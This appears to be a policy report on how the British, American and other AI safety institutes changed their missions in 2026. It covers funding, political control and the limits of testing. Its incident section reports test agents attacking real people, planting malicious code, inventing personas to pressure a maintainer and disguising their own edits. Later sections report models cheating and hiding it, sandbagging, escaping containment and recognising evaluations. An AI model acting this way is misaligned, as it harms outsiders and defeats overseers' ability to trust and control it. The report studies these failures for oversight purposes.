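The changes in 2026 were more abrupt, and officials explained them less. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the institute's director. The White House removed him four days later, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

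In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the institute's agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order for a classified process to measure how good AI models are at hacking. He gave the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, and let the head of the NSA decide when to share results with developers and researchers. About a week later, news outlets reported that the White House had told the institute to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

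Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, asking them to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) dates Congress's questions about the halt to August, but Budd had objected two months earlier. He is from the president's party and supported a larger role for the National Security Agency, but wanted it and the institute to work together.

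There is a decent argument for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how well a model finds software flaws could help an attacker choose a tool. But that is a reason to leave out details, and the British institute has published useful findings about a model with the same dangers. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos but kept it from the public for fear that the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The British institute released its findings on Mythos six days later, and security experts cited them widely, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

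The American institute no longer publishes its findings about particular models, which are the results a company or a minister would most often want to keep quiet. But ABC News is a little too broad in saying that the institute has stopped publishing its research, because late in 2026 NIST was still taking comments on the institute's draft guide to measuring uplift.

Testing itself has continued much as before, according to two people who spoke to Transformer. The institute still has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who previously led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But nobody is required to follow their advice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to take Mythos and a related model, Fable, offline. The institute had apparently tested the model only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly received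 a briefing on what it could do. Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence, and that the outcome depended on a contest among people close to the president.

Transformer also points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published accounts of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from the American one. Confidentiality may explain some of the difference, since the American agreements provide for private exchange of results.

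The halt fits the definition of political redirection because the White House imposed it. It also partly resembles mission drift, because nobody openly decided that the institute should stop informing the public. The halt clearly fails the openness standard for a legitimate change of mission. Staff may be keeping quiet partly to protect an institute with no statute and very little money, but their own government's orders would be enough to explain their silence.

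### Closer to the White House

By November 2026 the institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. ABC News reports that critics fear political appointees could change or bury findings to suit the AI companies.

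Other people think the new arrangement could help by giving the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. They have a point about prominence, because in June the people making the decision made little use of the institute's test results on the model at the centre of a national argument. The British institute also has close ties to the head of government, and these seem to have increased its influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

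Leung's two jobs are publicly known, and the British institute still publishes. But when an arrangement is informal, outsiders cannot learn what the White House asked for or whether staff changed a finding because of it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with its draft rules, though a presidential order at least sets out the procedure.

Closeness to the White House has not yet brought the institute the money hoped for. The institute had about $15 million to spend in 2026 because a $10 million loan, spread over two years, supplemented its usual $10 million. Transformer reported the loan in July, months before the news about the White House, so closeness can't be the reason for it. The loan probably explains why some accounts put British spending at six times the American figure and others at eight.

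OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and backing. This could be a sign of capture, since a company that expected tough treatment might be less keen. But the government had just delayed one of OpenAI's models before approving it, so OpenAI could sensibly prefer a technical body it knows to a struggle among presidential advisers.

The institute has work to do. In September, after several AI agents had escaped their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration hasn't explained who will check that the companies are policing themselves.

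### What Britain's institute stopped covering

The British renaming came first. In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wrote in a letter that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and matched what the public expected of it. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It would get a new team on the criminal misuse of AI, and would test models from any country, whether or not the public could download them.

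Kyle also told Parliament, in a statement headed "AI Security Institute", that the team had "always focussed on" these priorities. That isn't quite right, because the 2023 founding paper listed bias, under effects on society, among the subjects for early tests. The staff may never have done much about bias, in which case Kyle described their practice accurately, but he was still removing it from the plan.

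His best argument was that others would deal with bias. He pointed to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of reducing bias, and to its work on AI assurance (checks that an AI system is fit to use). Neither replaces testing the newest models for bias before release. The promise also depended on a department that no longer exists.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, noted that the UK institute would be working with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory just as companies were starting to sell AI models for military use. She welcomed the possibility that it would examine the dangers of such models, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could clear them for use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

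Khlaaf identified a real conflict, since a government that wants to buy a technology has a motive to find it acceptable. It is too early to say whether her fear has come true. Much of the institute's work with defence and intelligence bodies is secret, so outsiders can't check whether its reports on military systems are too lenient. Its ties to these bodies have grown, and in September 2025 it took on an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency.

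The AI Security Institute still works on more than security, though. In June 2026 it listed a new test of whether AI systems identify themselves as AI when people ask, in five languages and in both text and speech. The test is part of its research on human influence, a subject close to the manipulation that the founders wanted tested. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also covers loss of control. For example, it tracks how well models perform on simplified versions of copying themselves to other computers and of speeding up AI research.

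So the renaming was an open political redirection that dropped part of one of the four subjects on the original list. The change was bigger than Kyle admitted, but much smaller than some people would guess from the removal of the word "safety".

### Europe and Asia

The European Union narrowed its list in a similar way, although its AI Office is a regulator. In July 2025 the Office published a code of practice for companies that make the most advanced models. Outside experts wrote the code in a process run by the Office. Their first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks. Under the final version, companies must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must still consider threats to fundamental rights when deciding what else to assess.

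Company lobbying could have produced that result, but so could an honest attempt to write a short list of the worst things a frontier model might do. The European change was also easier to defend than the British one, because other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination by AI systems used in areas such as hiring, and somebody else therefore has a legal duty to watch for it.

South Korea's institute opened only in November 2024, so it has a shorter record to judge. A national AI law that took effect in January 2026 gave it a firmer legal footing than the British and American bodies have. That July, an international network of institutes met in Seoul. Its ten members include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the EU and the United States. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation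 and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

That name suits American officials who dislike the word "safety", but names are poor evidence of what an institute does. Australia calls its newer body an AI Safety Institute, and the British institute gave its most alarming warning nearly two years after it dropped the word from its name.

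### Seventeen days without American models

The British institute's most serious access problem came from another government. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. By 9 September the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute, and Burnham was asked about it in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

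On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", for putting American reviewers first.

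The White House then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day, British ministers confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption was probably longer. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the refusal reported in September was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. If both refusals had the same cause, the institute went without access for at least 32 days.

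The institute hadn't chosen any of this, so it was not mission drift, but it is a useful test for self-preservation. Staff had just learned how easily they could lose access to the models they depend on, and the theories of co-optation and reputation both predict that the institute would treat the companies more gently afterwards.

The evidence that AI safety institutes have moved away from their founding missions is weak. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". The institute has never been able to mandate anything, so this is little evidence that it was trying to placate companies. Eleven days later, it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), which examines why one of Anthropic's models had attacked people outside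 a test. An institute desperate for Anthropic's goodwill might have delayed publication. However, Anthropic had done its own analysis of the same behaviour, so the report probably did the company little harm.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer count on early access. It regained access to the models through diplomacy, and a future British government might be on worse terms with Washington.

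### A test that reached real people

The attack the institute investigated had happened during one of its own tests. In July 2026, staff gave AI agents a hacking challenge in a cyber range, a simulated computer network. They made 122 runs with seven models to compare an old range with a new one. To measure the models' full capabilities, they left internet access open and switched off the filters that companies use to block hacking.

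In ten of the runs, agents acted outside the simulation against real people and organisations. The counts below come from the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), except the split of the ten runs and the row for the other models, which follow from its totals.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
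| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a publicly used software project, then invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left messages and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

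The incident began on 25 July, but staff did not discover it until 28 July, when a general security alarm detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended every run within an hour and stopped all related tests. In August they published an account and said they intended to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the case. They kept the highest-risk hacking tests on hold until they had tightened internet access and added live monitoring. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume.

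The most important admission is that staff had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier, weaker models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This resembles the attachment to routine that Merton described. The institute's purpose was to minimise surprise, but its staff hadn't anticipated how far the agents would go.

In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to Parliament on 7 September, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) criticised the testers more harshly than the institute had. The institute had described its settings as common practice in AI testing, but Narayan said that existing best practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, made a similar criticism,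 warning that "relying on detection alone after the fact" would not be enough (quoted in Martin).

The institute avoids some blame in its account. Staff wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", but nobody had designed the test to uncover it, and an unrelated alarm detected it. They also stressed how few runs went wrong. The overall rate was ten out of 122, or about 8%, but for Mythos 5 it was nine out of 43, or about 21%, which is more worrying for anyone thinking of using that model. Some agents built on what others had left behind, so the runs weren't independent and 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how often it would happen again. Still, the institute published the numbers that let other people work this out.

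The disclosure partly counts against self-preservation. Hiding the affair would have been difficult and foolish, because the fake accounts and malicious code were on a public website and GitHub had to know about them. OpenAI and Anthropic had also reported incidents of their own, which made honesty less embarrassing. But the institute could have published something much vaguer or taken much longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over a year to publish its reasons for letting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep running.

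The institute was less prompt with Parliament. On the day of Narayan's statement, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that it had left a request from his House of Commons committee unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. It was dealing with a security incident and a change of department that summer, so this may have been simple disorganisation. But a committee chair can't be expected to know that, and the institute should answer Parliament's requests promptly if it wants Parliament's trust.

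### The warning of 29 November

The best evidence that the British institute still serves its founding purpose is the letter its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026. They told him that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and that AI which improves itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that nobody had reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems.

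Their main conclusion was that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said they were "highly uncertain" about this, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Officials who mainly wanted to avoid blame would probably not have written that letter until they had firmer evidence. British officials faced with BSE chose to reassure the public instead. The letter also goes beyond the hacking and weapons tests that produce the institute's clearest results.

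The letter is weaker evidence of independence from ministers, because its warning helped Burnham. He asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it to a parliamentary committee on the same day, while announcing that AI would top the agenda when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. The warning may not have annoyed all the companies either, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for governments to "pace the frontier".

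A harder test would be a warning that the prime minister didn't want to hear. The Food Standards Agency has a legal right to publish its advice to ministers, but the AI Security Institute has no such right because it has no statute. If Burnham had preferred to keep the letter private, the public might never have seen it.

### More tasks and more money

Success has brought the British institute a good deal of extra work. Since the criminal misuse team of 2025, ministers have involved it in:

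- developing best practice for companies that build frontier models
- planning, with the National Cyber Security Centre, how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents
- publishing details of new international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami
- helping other countries to make frontier models safe

The agent work followed directly from the incidents of summer 2026, according to the dates and aims in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). That looks like healthy adaptation, since nobody had put such work on the list in 2023. The work on standards is closer to the limits of the original mission. Founding ministers said the institute wouldn't decide what the rules should be, and it still insists that it only offers expertise. But people who help write a standard may become reluctant to notice dangers it doesn't cover.

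The institute's funding is harder to trace than its tasks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes £500 million from the latest Budget, but that covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI. Narayan announced £115 million for AI biosecurity and a response team for agent incidents, but did not say that the institute would get any of it. Adding these sums to the institute's budget would make it look several times larger than it is.

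Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry that the institute will spread its technical staff too thin. They advise it not to become a research funder, for instance, although it already gives grants to outside researchers. Yet their first proposal is for the institute to help British firms that test AI systems become trusted suppliers and win contracts. They accept that this would need "a conscious political decision" to widen its remit.

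Having an institute help testing firms sell their services would be risky. Testing firms are not reactor builders, but the institute would gain an interest in their success and would find it awkward to report that their methods didn't work. Carrigan's comparison of American agencies also gives some reason to expect a body with two kinds of job to perform worse.

Drift could still begin with sensible additions like these if each one takes a few people away from looking for dangers that nobody has listed. Outsiders would find this hard to see. The AI Security Institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive, so the public can't tell how many of its staff still have time for that search.

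## What makes new AI risks hard for an institute to track?

Even without interference from ministers, an institute's staff would struggle to keep looking for dangers not already on their list. Their tests become too easy within months, models increasingly detect signs that they are being tested, and companies decide how much the testers can see. Staff would naturally rely on whatever measures still give clear numbers. There is good evidence that AI testers face these pressures, but much less that the pressures have changed what an institute does.

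### Tests that wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that testers give to every model to compare their scores. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best known, contains 500 real faults from open-source software. The model reads a description of each fault and writes a repair, and hidden automatic tests check whether the repair works. Three engineers checked each problem before OpenAI released the set in August 2024. AI companies widely reported their scores on it when they launched new models.

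OpenAI stopped reporting its own scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Engineers had re-examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the hidden tests rejected correct repairs, for example because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Some of the answers had also appeared in models' training data. OpenAI checked one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of certain problems or their official repairs, sometimes word for word.

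These faults make a high score hard to interpret. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed, so a good programmer who had never seen the answers might score 84% at most. The best models had already reached 80.9%. Gains much beyond that would probably come from remembering the answers.

The British institute had used SWE-bench for one comparison in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* two months earlier, although its staff warned that models might be reaching the test's limit. Most of the institute's own tests are private, which protects them from leaking into training data but doesn't stop them from becoming too easy. People with doctorates score about 38% on its private biology questions. Models overtook these experts in early 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher. Ministers wouldn't learn much from an even higher score about whether an amateur could make something dangerous.

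So the institute also runs slower studies with people. In one, non-experts wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus, and the odds of producing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for those with an AI model as for those with only the internet. Such results are much closer to what ministers need to know, but the studies take far more work than an automatically marked quiz.

Harder tests also cost more. The evaluator METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, with the horizon doubling about every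 3.6 months.

To find out how long a task takes, testers usually have to pay people to do it. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours could easily cost more than a million dollars. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow tenfold in a year, and an equally demanding set of tasks would then cost about $10 million. The American institute had about $15 million for all its work in 2026. Testers can instead ask experts to estimate the times, as the British institute does for its hacking tasks, but estimates are more likely to be wrong.

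Tasks that require judgement need people to mark them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks that METR tried. Models designed new AI tests, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. An institute that has to produce a result for every new model will find it much easier to use coding and hacking tasks that a computer can mark. Even accurate scores could become merely a defensible metric if staff stopped asking what else the models could do.

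### Models that recognise a test

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported that it had automatically searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. It found no model planning to do this, though in a few cases a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

A year later, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The institute had predicted in May that AI systems would become harder to oversee, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found some of the changes coming "faster than we anticipated".

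A clean test result could be less reassuring if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that officials think there is a 20% chance that a model is untrustworthy. An untrustworthy model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. The officials run 100 tests and see no misbehaviour.

| | Model never suspects a test | Model suspects 96 tests in 100 |
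|---|---|---|
| Tests that could expose it | 100 | 4 |
| Chance that an untrustworthy model passes them all | 1 in 38,000 | 66% |
| Chance that this model is untrustworthy, given that it passed | 1 in 150,000 | 14% |

If the model suspects nearly every test, a hundred clean results only reduce the officials' doubt from 20% to 14%. A second hundred would reduce it to about 10%.

This is close to a worst case, because a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it, or believe it and behave no differently. Little is known about how much suspicion changes behaviour, which is what matters. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the records from one set of audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate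 of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that thinks nothing is real may behave worse rather than better. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the British institute's July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model appears to think it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model appears to think this.

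According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and the institute already disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. Until somebody settles this, a good score can't show that the training worked.

Tests of ability are less affected than tests of behavior when a model knows it is being tested. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it knew about the test. A model could still hide an ability by deliberately underperforming, known as sandbagging, and the institute's methods for detecting this became less accurate on a harder task. But for now, findings about hacking and biology are easier to defend than findings about whether a model will behave well, which gives managers a respectable reason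 to assign more staff to those two areas.

### Depending on the companies

An institute that relies on voluntary access to a company's models may become timid. A blunt public finding does good once, but losing the company's cooperation would damage every later test of its models. If a director thinks next year's access is worth twenty blunt reports, then any risk above 5% of losing it makes silence look sensible. The company doesn't need to threaten anybody, and the director can honestly believe that keeping quiet serves the mission.

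The British institute has a lot to lose, as became clear when it went weeks without new American models in autumn 2026. It has also expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind and started one with Microsoft.

Gujarat's pollution auditors remain the best evidence that this kind of dependence changes what examiners report. In AI, the clearest recent example of a company's control over evidence involves METR, a private body. METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because the details could help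 other AI developers. That is a sensible reason, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

The British institute didn't identify the models or companies behind the test results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts needed ten minutes to get around one system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Customers can't learn from the report which company had the weaker safeguards. The institute said it wanted to show trends instead of comparing companies. Naming the systems could also have helped attackers choose a target.

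The AI Security Institute's choices about which models to name give mixed evidence of timidity. A summary of its later research on hacking names two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but calls their rivals only "frontier closed models", which is consistent with timidity. But the institute named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models when it reported the July incident, which was much more embarrassing for the companies than a table of scores.

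None of this shows that staff softened a finding to please a company. Proof would require something like either a draft report, a request from the company and a weaker final version, or an account from somebody who was there. Outsiders have had little chance to notice any softening. Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with the government and AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

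Limited access can also distort results, even when nobody is being timid. The institute often can't fine-tune the models it tests (train them further for a particular purpose), so its staff admit they may underestimate what the models can do.

### What counts as success

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) was the institute's parent department until July 2026. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT (2026) praised the institute for testing more than 30 models, publishing the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, securing access agreements, hiring technical staff and developing Inspect, free software that other testers use. The table also includes a result from the institute's work on safeguards.

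| Reported success | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| More than 30 models tested | How hard the testers looked, and what they looked for |
| A general way around the safeguards of every system tested | Whether companies fixed the weaknesses, and dangers that need no attacker |
| Research published | Whether anyone with power over a company acted on it |
| Inspect in use by other testers | Whether those testers look for the right dangers |
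| Access agreements with the major companies | What the companies hold back |
| More than 100 technical staff | How many are free to look for new dangers |

If a department counts access agreements with companies as an achievement, a director who loses one has failed by the department's own measure, even if an honest report caused the loss.

Nothing suggests that anyone has turned these figures into targets. The institute had already put the number of models at "over 30" in December 2025, so it doesn't seem to have been rushing to increase it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people neglect uncounted work only when counted work is rewarded. But ministers promised in 2023 to maintain funding only if the institute could show a continued need for it, and these figures are the obvious evidence to give them.

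DSIT's department-wide measures are more worrying. It tracked twelve indicators, and the only one about AI was the share of businesses using it, which rose from 10% to 25% in two years. Under the heading "technology you can trust", the only indicator was the share of adults who had seen potentially harmful material online. At the end of the year the department listed ten principal risks, and danger from advanced AI wasn't among them. One of the ten concerned surprise, and officials used a "Tech Surprise Matrix" to look for it, but they were worried about missing technologies that could make the country richer or stronger.

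An indicator depends on data that somebody collects, and no official statistic measures how close a country is to losing control of an AI system. Still, a minister who relied on DSIT's indicators would see AI only as something businesses should use more of. The institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which could choose different indicators.

Numbers also tend to reach the public without their caveats. The institute's director listed the *Frontier AI Trends Report* first among ten achievements for 2025 and said it had put "hard numbers" behind what AI systems could do. One of those numbers, the increase from ten minutes to seven hours, came from two systems and one kind of misuse. Staff warned in the report that progress on safeguards could look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and dangers they measured. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI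 Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, instead said "huge strides are being made", although officials also mentioned that protection varied between companies and that every system was still vulnerable.

### What the institute had foreseen by July 2026

A testing programme is much more likely to include a danger once somebody can test for it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows this in its chapter on loss of control, a very broad subject that staff narrowed to two abilities they could score. One was self-replication, where a model copies itself to other computers. The best models' success rate on a set of simplified tasks rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The other was sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test, mostly in cases where the testers had asked it to.

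Staff made a similar choice about AI's effects on society, studying those closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". That's reasonable for a technical laboratory, and economists can study the economic effects. But a new danger outside the laboratory's range could get little attention because there is no data on it, as happened with PFAS at the EPA.

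The incidents of summer 2026 are a good test of this approach. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after communicating and working together. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also escaped supposedly secure environments and broke into companies. The British institute's own agents then targeted real people during a hacking test.

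The institute had foreseen most elements of these risks. Its research agenda covered autonomous systems that take harmful actions, according to Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*. By March 2026 it was also working on the possibility that developers might lose control of highly intelligent systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. By late May it had found that AI hacking ability was growing faster than its earlier trends, and had warned separately that oversight could weaken.

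The most specific warning came on 22 July. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute had tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The institute's own incident began three days later.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't mention the possibility that an agent would attack outsiders during a test. Its chapter on hacking is about people who misuse models, and its chapter on loss of control is about copying and sandbagging. A model that attacks a stranger to complete an exercise its testers gave it doesn't fit in either. Staff also didn't discuss agents helping each other across separate runs. At the time, models usually got no further than the easiest of the first three stages in one of the institute's simulated networks. This was some reason to think that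 an agent with internet access couldn't do much damage, but within months it was no longer a good one.

Hindsight can give the institute too much credit or too much blame. "Harmful actions" by autonomous systems could describe almost any AI accident, so including the phrase in a research agenda wasn't much of a prediction. The cheating result was a real warning, and staff presumably knew about it before newspapers reported it. But they needed to connect it with the growth in hacking ability and ask what both meant for their own test environment. The EPA had a similar difficulty when separate offices handled air, water and waste. Published documents can't show whether the institute's teams had discussed the cheating result with each other.

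The incidents have since changed the institute's view of when danger begins. Its founders planned to test finished models before public release, but in October 2026 the AI Security Institute wrote that risks were "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself". The institute has also begun to study the behaviour it missed. Järviniemi and colleagues could test for that behaviour in simulation because by then they had a real attack to copy.

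## How should an AI safety institute be chartered?

Neither the British nor the American institute has a charter in law. A minister narrowed the British institute's remit with a speech and a letter, and the White House, without announcing it, stopped the American institute from publishing findings about particular models. A charter can force politicians to make such changes openly, even if it can't prevent them all. It can also give staff a right to things they now have to bargain for.

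### The current proposals

Members of Congress have proposed several charters for the American institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act has advanced the furthest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it with four colleagues on 18 June 2026, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026). The House science committee passed it unanimously that month. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also drafted the much broader Great American AI Act, which would block state AI laws for three years, as Kelley reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Senators Todd Young and Maria Cantwell introduced a third bill.

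| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act (draft) | Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Measure AI risks, share information and support American leadership in AI | Write voluntary standards, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices |
| Home | NIST | Commerce Department, outside NIST | NIST |
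| Dealings with companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Would license the auditors that companies must hire | Uses public or volunteered information |
| Progress | Passed by a House committee | Not introduced by July 2026 | Introduced in the Senate |

The state-law provision all but ended the Great American AI Act's chances in this Congress, according to Transformer, so its sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately. One part became the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In September, Democrats Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act at once (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day later, Saxena reported that none of the bills in *11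 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) had reached the House floor. Their progress since then is unclear, but any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said he would legislate to make companies' testing agreements binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. Neither had happened by late 2026, and it isn't clear whether Burnham's government will revive the plan.

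### Statute or ministerial direction?

An institute that ministers create by announcement can start and change quickly. Britain's institute moved to the Cabinet Office without an Act of Parliament. But ministers can close such an institute just as quickly. In Lewis's study, American agencies with a statute faced roughly half the yearly risk of termination of those without one, although lawmakers may give statutes mostly to agencies that already have strong support.

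A statute wouldn't have prevented most of the redirection described so far. The Food Standards Agency kept its legal objective but lost staff, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a statute but now needs White House agreement for its main rules. A long statute is also hard to amend when the technology changes. So the law should probably contain only what staff can't secure for themselves, such as access to models and a duty to publish. Test methods can go in a plan that the institute rewrites every year.

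### A purpose or a list?

A charter can cause goal displacement from the first day. Under the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, the institute's mission would be to help others develop voluntary best practices. Its seventeen functions would include examining the supply chain for computer chips, finding ways to detect AI-generated images and keeping a list of occupations that need more training. Staff could do all seventeen well without ever warning the government about a new danger.

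The House bill is better. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) gives seven examples of attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with a model or tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, but lets the director evaluate any system that seems relevant. The commerce secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on new AI capabilities that might affect national or economic security, including those that systems could plausibly gain in the next few years.

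But the House bill would also have the institute support American leadership in AI. Carrigan's comparison of federal agencies is a reason to be wary of such combinations, so if lawmakers insist on both aims, they should at least say which comes first. Clauses like these would do that, and would define the mission by its purpose:

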